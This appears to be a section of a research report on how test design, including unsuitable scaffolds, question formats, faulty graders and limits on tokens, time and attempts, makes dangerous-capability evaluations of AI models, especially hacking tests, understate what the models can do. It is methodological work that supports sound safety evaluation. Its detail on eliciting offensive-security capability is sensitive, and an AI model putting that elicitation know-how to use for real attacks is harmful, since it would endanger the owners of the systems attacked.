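At 20 attempts, Naptime's advantage for GPT-4 Turbo was 0.34 before the fix and 0.23 after it. The shortcut had inflated the gain by about half, but most of the gain was real. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the fix made little difference. (Glazunov and Brand's headline figure is a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. GPT-4 Turbo's row in their own table starts at 0.16.)

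The corrected scores also show that removing one hurdle at a time can be misleading. Allowing 20 attempts raises GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 0.26 to 0.32, and so does using Naptime with one attempt. Doing both raises it to 0.55, presumably because extra attempts help more when the model can test its ideas. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in a single Naptime attempt than with the original prompt, so an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that tools didn't help.

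Naptime's step limit also added extraneous difficulty. When Glazunov and Brand doubled it to 32 steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over 20 attempts on the uncorrected tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76.

### Was Meta's conclusion wrong?

The models were probably not ready for practical use at the time. Glazunov and Brand took this view, writing that "substantial progress is still needed" before such tools would affect the daily work of security researchers. Meta's programs were short, always contained a flaw and always took their input the same way. In a large real system, much of the work is finding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control.

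The benchmark's format therefore added difficulty that real exploitation doesn't have, although the underlying tasks were easier. Bhatt and colleagues had written that if models could reliably solve tests of this kind, that would indicate a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo did reliably solve the buffer overflow tests in Naptime, but Project Zero saw no such breakthrough. So a low score was poor evidence of inability, and even a high score was not strong evidence of a practical threat. Project Zero's experience of real vulnerability research supported Meta's conclusion better than the scores did.

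*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the next version of the benchmark, acknowledges that Meta's researchers used zero-shot prompting, meaning a bare request without worked examples, and that Naptime had shown how tools and scaffolding could improve the results. They planned to explore this later. In another test, they had Llama 3 models attack a Windows server on their own. The models could run commands and react to the output, but every attempt at exploitation failed over 85 runs, and Meta judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks low because of the models' "very limited assessed capabilities". The researchers also conceded that they had not tried advanced prompting and that skilled users might do better with fine-tuning or an agent framework. Because the elicitation was weak, the 85 failed runs support the low-risk judgement much less than their number might suggest.

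Models have since become very good at finding flaws in real software. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that Google's Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, found its first real-world vulnerability in late 2024. The flaw was in the database software SQLite, and existing automated testing had missed it. A year later, Big Sleep's public list had more than 70 vulnerabilities. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI systems were finding flaws faster than companies and governments could fix them, and that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed that year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. In the same month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its cyber model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the kernel,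 or core, of the Linux operating system.

These are different models, so their record is not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo could have done the same in 2024. But Glazunov and Brand had warned that a badly designed test might cause evaluators to overlook a breakthrough, and that possibility makes later score jumps hard to interpret. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the success rate on a private set of hard challenges stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data and changes in scaffolding. Because both the models and the scaffolds changed, the results can't show how much of the earlier near-zero score was due to the models' inability.

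### CORE-Bench and the wrong scaffold

A model can do badly even with tools if they don't suit it. CORE-Bench measures whether an agent can reproduce published scientific results. In the hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code, installs what it needs, runs it and answers questions about the output. This skill is not dangerous in itself, but the test has shown one of the largest documented effects of changing a model's scaffold.

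The Princeton group that maintains the CORE-Bench leaderboard built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with that scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. Sayash Kapoor gave the group's account in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025.

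Correcting the grading raised the score again, to 95%. The group had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a statistical range of those results. Where the three runs agreed exactly, the range had zero width, so tiny rounding differences counted as errors. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The group checked eight tasks by hand and marked the answers correct, and removed a ninth because it depended on a dataset no longer online. Nobody had noticed most of these problems when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them.

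The first score was therefore 53 points too low, about 36 because of the scaffold and 17 because of the grading. Higher spending does not explain the difference, since the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the cost of the 78% run as $87 and the costs of the two Opus 4.5 runs that scored 42% as $153 and $169. In the standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 had also scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.1, which got 51%, so anyone using the leaderboard to watch for growing capabilities would have seen a decline.

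Other models responded differently to the switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The Princeton group was unsure why the effects differed. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The group had assumed that a single scaffold could serve all models, but now doubted it.

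Using a common scaffold is reasonable for ranking models, but for an inability argument, evaluators need to find out what one model can do in the best setup an attacker could get. Claude Code is a commercial product, so an attacker with an unsuitable scaffold could install a better one in minutes. The mismatch between model and scaffold is therefore an extraneous difficulty. Real reproduction work may still be harder than the test, as Kapoor noted, because the benchmark includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and asks for only some of each paper's results.

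### How much do the tools matter by themselves?

A jump of 36 points from a new scaffold is unusual. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered a median of 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score when Liu and Han removed either its file-editing tools or its shell, the interface for typing commands.

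The CORE-Bench scores also come from 45 tasks and mostly from single runs. Liu and Han calculated that a comparison of this size would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time. The nine points that Opus 4.1 lost and the 13 that Sonnet 4 gained could easily be luck, but the 36 that Opus 4.5 gained are far too many to be.

They did find exceptions, which depended on the model. A scaffold called OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently in part because it did not let the model continue answers that had hit a length limit. OpenCode led one of the other scaffolds by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. Liu and Han also cite an earlier study in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could not have told whether it came from the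 minimal connection or a lack of skill.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) varied only the tools. Its six toolsets let a model do roughly the same things in different ways, such as through a plain command line, separate tools for searching and editing, or Python. Three models each tried to fix 65 software bugs ten times with each toolset, 11,700 runs in total. Average success rates were similar across toolsets, but consistency differed. The weakest model's estimated chance of solving a bug nine times in a row rose from 2.0% with the command line alone to 9.4% with separate tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 25% to 28%. The weaker model had been making more malformed commands and broken edits. Such slips matter less than the average success rate in a test of whether a model can ever succeed, but they would compound over a long attack.

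Government institutes from several countries ran a similar test with hacking challenges. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers removed either the command-line tool or the Python tool from two models, while the instructions still mentioned both. Success rates fell slightly, and a statistical analysis found no significant effect. The models usually found a workaround, such as running commands from inside Python. But on the easier set of challenges, losing the Python tool multiplied one model's token use by 13 and the other's by 120. Under a tight token limit, the missing tool might have made them fail.

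These small effects are compatible with Naptime's large one. In all of the 2026 experiments, the model could still reason, run code and see the results. Even when the Python tool was removed, Python was still installed on the machine. Meta's format removed all three abilities. Evaluators of current models should therefore worry more about a test that forbids reasoning, execution or feedback than about one with slightly awkward tools.

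Awkward tools are a bigger problem for small models. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 32.5 on one benchmark in a scaffold called ZeroClaw but only 12.2 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Training it in ZeroClaw alone raised the scores to 46.0 and 16.8. Training it instead in three scaffolds, including both of these, raised them to 48.5 and 32.5. Compared with training in ZeroClaw alone, this added only 2.5 points in ZeroClaw but almost 16 in Codex, so most of the extra gain in Codex probably came from practice with the scaffold rather than greater skill at the tasks. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small models also perform better when tools are renamed to fit what the models already know, for example from "Figlet" to "ascii_converter".

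Evaluators are advised to fine-tune a model before declaring it incapable, but they may lose much of what the training gained if they run the dangerous-capability test in a different scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model that solved 10 to 12 more tasks after training in one scaffold, but did little or no better than the untrained model on a different benchmark in another scaffold. The change of benchmark may account for some of the loss.

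Trying more than one scaffold is an easy precaution, provided that evaluators look at individual tasks as well as averages. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares models in their developers' own scaffolds and in Inspect, a common evaluation framework, on 570 cases. A Qwen model succeeded on 75 cases only in its developer's scaffold and on 59 only in Inspect. Some of those differences are probably chance, as Liu and Han's reruns suggest. But an argument that a model lacks a capability has to count every task that the model can solve in either scaffold. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind checked that their results were consistent by running their hacking challenges in their own scaffold and in one from the company that had built the challenges. This guards against a fault in one scaffold, but if both lack a tool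 that the model needs, the model will fail in both and the consistent results will be misleading.

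## Can question formats, puzzles and strict grading hide a skill?

A model can have every tool it needs and still fail because of a test's wording, presentation or marking. Most of the good evidence comes from grammar exercises, puzzles and software repair rather than from tests of dangerous capabilities, so the size of an effect in these studies is a poor guide to its size in a test of hacking or virology. The causes do carry over, because tests of dangerous capabilities also use multiple-choice questions, diagrams and automatic graders.

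### Writing an answer or choosing one

Hu and Frank came closest to a controlled experiment. They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). These were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. For each ability, Hu and Frank compared a version of the test with heavy extra demands and a version with light ones.

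In one comparison, Hu and Frank had the model either write an answer or choose one from a fixed set. They counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. They tested analogical reasoning with patterns of digits that the model had to continue, and reflective reasoning with trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

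The other pair compared asking a model about language with measuring its knowledge directly from the probabilities it assigns to text. For word prediction, Hu and Frank gave the model a passage and measured the probability it assigned to the correct last word. Then they put the passage inside a question about which word was most likely to come next, and measured the probability of the correct word again. For grammar, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to the same sentence ending in "chairs". In the more demanding version, the model had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence was more correct.

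Heavier demands usually hurt smaller models more, and the link with size was statistically significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), analogical reasoning (p = 0.009) and, barely, grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the trick questions, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested ten training snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model on analogies and word prediction. In both cases, the ability showed up earlier on the less demanding version. The Pythia family was an exception to the pattern with size, since its gap on the tests that compared writing with choosing was about the same at every size. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia was trained on far less text than the others.

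Guessing may explain part of the gap between writing an answer and choosing one. A model with no idea of the answer will sometimes pick the right option from a list but will almost never write it, so weak models look better when choosing, even if they lack the skill. Guessing doesn't affect word prediction, where both versions measure the probability of the same word, so that result is the most convincing of the four. A list of options can also make a test harder. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

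A test format distorts comparisons between models when some handle it better than others. Suppose a small model succeeds at a skill 40% of the time and handles the format 25% of the time, while a larger model succeeds at the skill 60% of the time and handles the format 90% of the time. Their scores would be 10% and 54%. The larger model would look more than five times as capable, although its real success rate is only 1.5 times as high. A developer testing one model after another would see a sudden jump, most of it due to the format. The developer would also underestimate the small model more, and would be more inclined to release that model without safeguards.

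Producing an answer is usually part of the threat task, because someone who wants a working exploit or a laboratory protocol needs the model to write it. Choosing from a list is not part of that task, but it can be useful in a rule-out test, since a model that can't pick the right step out of a few plausible ones is unlikely to come up with that step by itself. A failure caused by a single wording is extraneous for nearly any attacker, because an attacker can rephrase the question, add examples or fine-tune an open model. Hu and Frank used only one wording for each of their prompted tests. A plain question should also be much less of an obstacle for current chat models than for the base models they tested, because developers train chat models to answer questions.

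### The collapse on Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, suffer a complete collapse in accuracy once a puzzle is big enough. The researchers used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

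The models had no tools and had to list every move in a fixed format. A simulator checked the list, and a single illegal move meant failure. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, or roughly 100 to 200 moves. On River Crossing, it mostly collapsed at three pairs, although the solution has only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of fundamental limits to the models' reasoning.

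Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Lawsen credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of his objections is decisive, because River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every failure against the models, so a model that correctly recognised a puzzle as impossible would have scored zero. They dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed well before six pairs.

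Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. He estimated ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen suggested that the models were cutting their answers short by choice, and cited an output in which a model stopped to avoid making its answer too long. This doesn't fit the failures Shojaee and colleagues describe. On eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and a model that was only shortening its answer would have stopped without making a wrong move.

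A constant rate of small slips can't explain the collapse, so the models must have made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew. If a model made a mistake once every 40 moves on average, and mistakes were independent, its chance of getting through the 255 moves for eight disks would be about 0.2%, which would look like a collapse. But its chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks would be only 46%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at that size. Random sampling of words doesn't explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues turned sampling off for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it still solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles.

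The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest possible solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Lawsen notes that the right method finds a good solution quickly, but that finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly for every large puzzle. A model that followed the instructions therefore attempted a much harder problem than the one the researchers graded.

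Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and says he could not afford enough trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so the models may have recalled the method without being able to work it out.

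Later experiments removed some of the disputed hurdles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model make each move with a tool and see the new position before choosing the next, but this did not delay the collapse either. So the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was largely real, at least for a model that had to choose every move itself.

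Small steps may have added another demand, though, because a model that knows the standard sequence by heart has to work out where a half-finished position belongs in it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns, which they expected to help, but the pair began to struggle at four disks. They often went back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

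River Crossing gave very different results. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. These cases are easier than their size suggests, because a simple routine solves them: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and so on until everyone is over. The model had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where there are few valid solutions. Still, the routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, so the model could handle a long list of moves.

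The ban on tools matters more to an inability argument than any of this. Shojaee and colleagues defended it by comparing their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable for studying unaided reasoning, but it is extraneous for most cyberattacks, because a hacker's model can write and run a program. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, tested two frontier models on a different step-by-step task, built from circuits. Both collapsed on long problems without tools, but running code largely prevented this. Working without code could be part of a threat task if each step required judgement that no program could supply, as when a model guides someone through a long laboratory procedure. Even then, the person could usually report what had happened and ask for a correction.

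### Misreading the picture

Apple's researchers tested their models on puzzles presented as text. If a test uses pictures, a model may fail because it misreads them. In the ARC puzzles, for example, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A model that miscounts the squares can find the right rule and still draw the wrong grid. Evaluators can check for this by giving the same grids as rows of numbers. But shapes that run down the page are harder to spot in that format, so a second failure wouldn't prove that the model can't work out the rule.

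*HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, points out that scores on many visual tests mix perception with language, prior knowledge and reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these by writing questions that each target one basic skill. They made 544 questions in groups of four close variants, choosing ones that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. They then ran 18 models on each question six times, without tools.

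Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these causes after reading one failed answer for each question and model. A second judge from a different developer agreed on 84% of the causes and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to perception errors. The 73% figure depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which came with a picture.

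Varying a model's reasoning effort gives better evidence that perception is a separate difficulty. Kelly and colleagues used a strict measure, the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each. When they turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, this chance fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. An evaluator who gives a failing model more time to think may therefore fix its reasoning errors but few of its visual ones.

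Evaluators can't rely on their own sense of what is easy to predict what a model will find easy. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones, while the models did the reverse. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 question types. A designer who adds a diagram to make a biology question clearer might make it harder for the model.

One badly chosen picture or phrase can greatly change a test's results. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three variants tested the same skill and produced only 11 wrong answers combined. A test with only the hard variant would have suggested that most of the models lacked the skill. Yet across the benchmark, nearly every model could solve at least one variant in nearly every group. An inability argument depends on whether a model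 can solve at least one variant, whereas Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models succeed every time.

Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result but then wrote down a different one. A grader that checks only the final line would miss the correct result, even though it appears earlier in the answer. Nearly all 132 cases came from the smallest models.

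Some threat tasks require reading pictures. A beginner who photographs a failed laboratory experiment may not know enough to describe what the picture shows, and an agent that operates a computer through screenshots has to find the right button. In other cases an attacker can type out the text in a diagram or give the agent a command line, so the difficulty of reading the picture is extraneous.

### Graders that reject working code

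Of these examples, SWE-bench, a test of software repair, comes closest to a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used it as one of several measures of whether its models were approaching the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous action. A model gets a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, and has to fix the problem. It succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests taken from the developers' original fix.

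But the developers wrote many of those tests to check only their own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the library scikit-learn. The bug report is a question about why a function ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model has to add a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model cannot see.

OpenAI audited the benchmark three times in different versions, and found serious faults each time:

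| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,699, chosen at random | 61.1% had tests that might reject valid fixes; 38.3% had vague descriptions |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or description |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731, of which 286 got a detailed review | About 30% were broken |

For the 2024 audit, 93 software developers examined the tasks, with three reviewing each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers reported a serious problem. This rule, which OpenAI admitted was probably too strict, removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty,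 as expected if the audit had removed impossible tasks.

The 500 tasks are nearly all of those that survived the audit. If GPT-4o solved 33% of them and 16% of the whole benchmark, it must have solved about 8% of the discarded tasks. If the discarded tasks were otherwise no harder than the rest, then as a rough estimate their faults blocked three in four correct solutions. The share blocked may be lower, since vague reports probably also describe harder problems.

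Even the cleaned set had many faults. By early 2026 the best models were scoring about 80% on it, and OpenAI wanted to know why they weren't improving faster. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests that required particular details of the code. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the task description. In one of these, the description covered one bug and the tests covered three.

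The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The best models were still failing 19%, so many of the remaining failures may have been due to flaws in the benchmark. But the flawed tasks weren't exactly the ones that models failed, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It had evidently been trained on some of the answers. In one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it had learned from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

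It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, while software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some of the faults made the benchmark easier. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models scored 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI notes that flaws like these can distort safety cases.

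Nearly all of these hidden requirements are extraneous for an attacker. What an exploit's functions are called doesn't affect whether it works. Malicious code may have to fit into an existing program, but the attacker would then know the requirements and could tell the model, or could paste in the error message and ask for another try. Repeated testing and better prompts also don't fix grading faults, such as the rounding errors in CORE-Bench. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that coding leaderboards should publish their audits, the hidden requirements in their tests and a second score on any cleaned-up set of tasks. Developers who cite a low score as evidence of safety have even more reason to publish this information.

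## How much do limits on time, tokens and attempts lower scores?

Nearly every test of an AI agent stops the agent at some point, often by limiting its time, tokens or steps (also called turns), where a step is usually one command and its result. The test may also limit the memory and processing power of the agent's machine, and the number of times the agent can start again. Evaluators need some limits, because an agent that never gives up would keep adding to the bill. But attackers can often get past a limit by renting a larger computer or spending a few more dollars on tokens, and then the limit is an extraneous difficulty. A limit is realistic only if money, the risk of detection or a shortage of materials would stop the attacker at about the same point.

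### Token budgets in hacking tests

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced with Irregular in March 2026, reports that larger token budgets now help models with hacking tasks. Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to think that token limits did little harm, because models given more tokens tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from a mistake. In the new tests, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 steps. Both used software that summarises earlier work, so that a model could continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

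An attacker could easily afford runs with a 50-million-token limit, which cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. A limit of a few million tokens is therefore an extraneous difficulty for almost anyone willing to pay for a hacking tool. The expense is mainly a problem for evaluators, who have to run many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Across models released over the previous year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the higher limit. A developer who tests with 2.5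 million tokens would therefore underestimate both what the models can do and how quickly they are improving.

A fixed token limit lowers scores most on the longest tasks, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. Its simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, including those that can complete the attack with more tokens. Real attacks on organisations can also take days, so a token limit is most likely to understate capability on the tests that most closely resemble the threat.

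The effect varies a great deal between fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind much of this work, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
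| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. When AISI started from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens, increasing it to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, a tight token limit should lower scores less on a written biology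 test than on a hacking test.

Limits on steps have a similar effect. In *Proof of Time* (2026), agents judged scientific ideas by searching a fixed collection of evidence, with a limit of 15, 30 or 50 messages. Most became much more accurate as the limit rose. Claude models gained the most, while GPT models levelled off earlier, so a low limit would understate some models' ability more than others'.

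### Memory and time on Terminal-Bench

A model can also fail because the machine it works on has too little memory or processing power. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its system shut down any task that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended memory and processing power to no limits. Without limits, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

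Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut errors by more than half but barely changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could now succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard software packages, and under a tight limit they ran out of memory before writing any code of their own. Repeating the attempt under the same limit wouldn't help such a model, because the packages still wouldn't fit in memory.

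The 6 points are mostly extraneous because an attacker can rent a bigger machine, except in an attack whose tools have to run on a small device or on the victim's computer. The effect is also small compared with that of larger token budgets. On SWE-bench, Anthropic found that five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Differences of this size matter for ranking models, but they would overturn an inability argument only if the score were close to the danger threshold or the argument depended on a few tasks that need a lot of memory.

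Anthropic's engineers noted that time limits could also affect scores, but didn't measure by how much. The best available figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench with a four-hour limit, about four times the usual one. It had scored 82% with the standard limits, according to *Section 6*, part of an online guide to the card. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same change, according to the guide's page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

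However, Anthropic had also switched to a corrected version of the tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 original tasks, and fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The corrections alone could therefore explain all of Mythos Preview's gain, so the effect of the extra time is unknown.

A limit on clock time penalises slow servers as well as slow thinking, and an attacker who can leave an agent running overnight faces no such limit. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since given every task in version 4.0 eight hours, after running the tasks with ample resources to find a setting that would not affect the scores. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does.

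### Counting more than one attempt

Many developers report pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. One run of a benchmark measures even that imprecisely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software repair and found that pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An inability argument usually needs pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

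$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. This calculation works for a single task but not for a benchmark's average score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task, ten attempts raise its average score from 10% to 65%. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others also averages 10%, but more attempts will not raise its score.

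Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Its reason, quoted in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), was that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily to a much higher one. This is a good reason even where an attacker gets only one attempt, because the attacker could improve the model beforehand. But ten tries are too few to detect such models reliably. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten about 35% of the time, and evaluators would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a success. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic and OpenAI later gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

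Giving a model credit for several attempts can greatly raise its score. In spring 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. A score of 0 means a poor starting solution, and 1 means a good solution written by a person. Stein-Perlman reports that the company first published a score of about 0.15 and later changed it to about 0.72 by giving the model credit for several attempts. The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the new score as 0.73 and says that Google recalculated it with METR's method.

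That method gives the agent a total of 32 hours, split into many short runs or fewer long ones. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report that followed, describes two versions, one with 43 runs of 45 minutes and one with 16 runs of two hours. Google made 64 short runs and 24 long ones, repeatedly drew random samples of 43 short runs or 16 long ones, and recorded the best score in each sample. The model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions.

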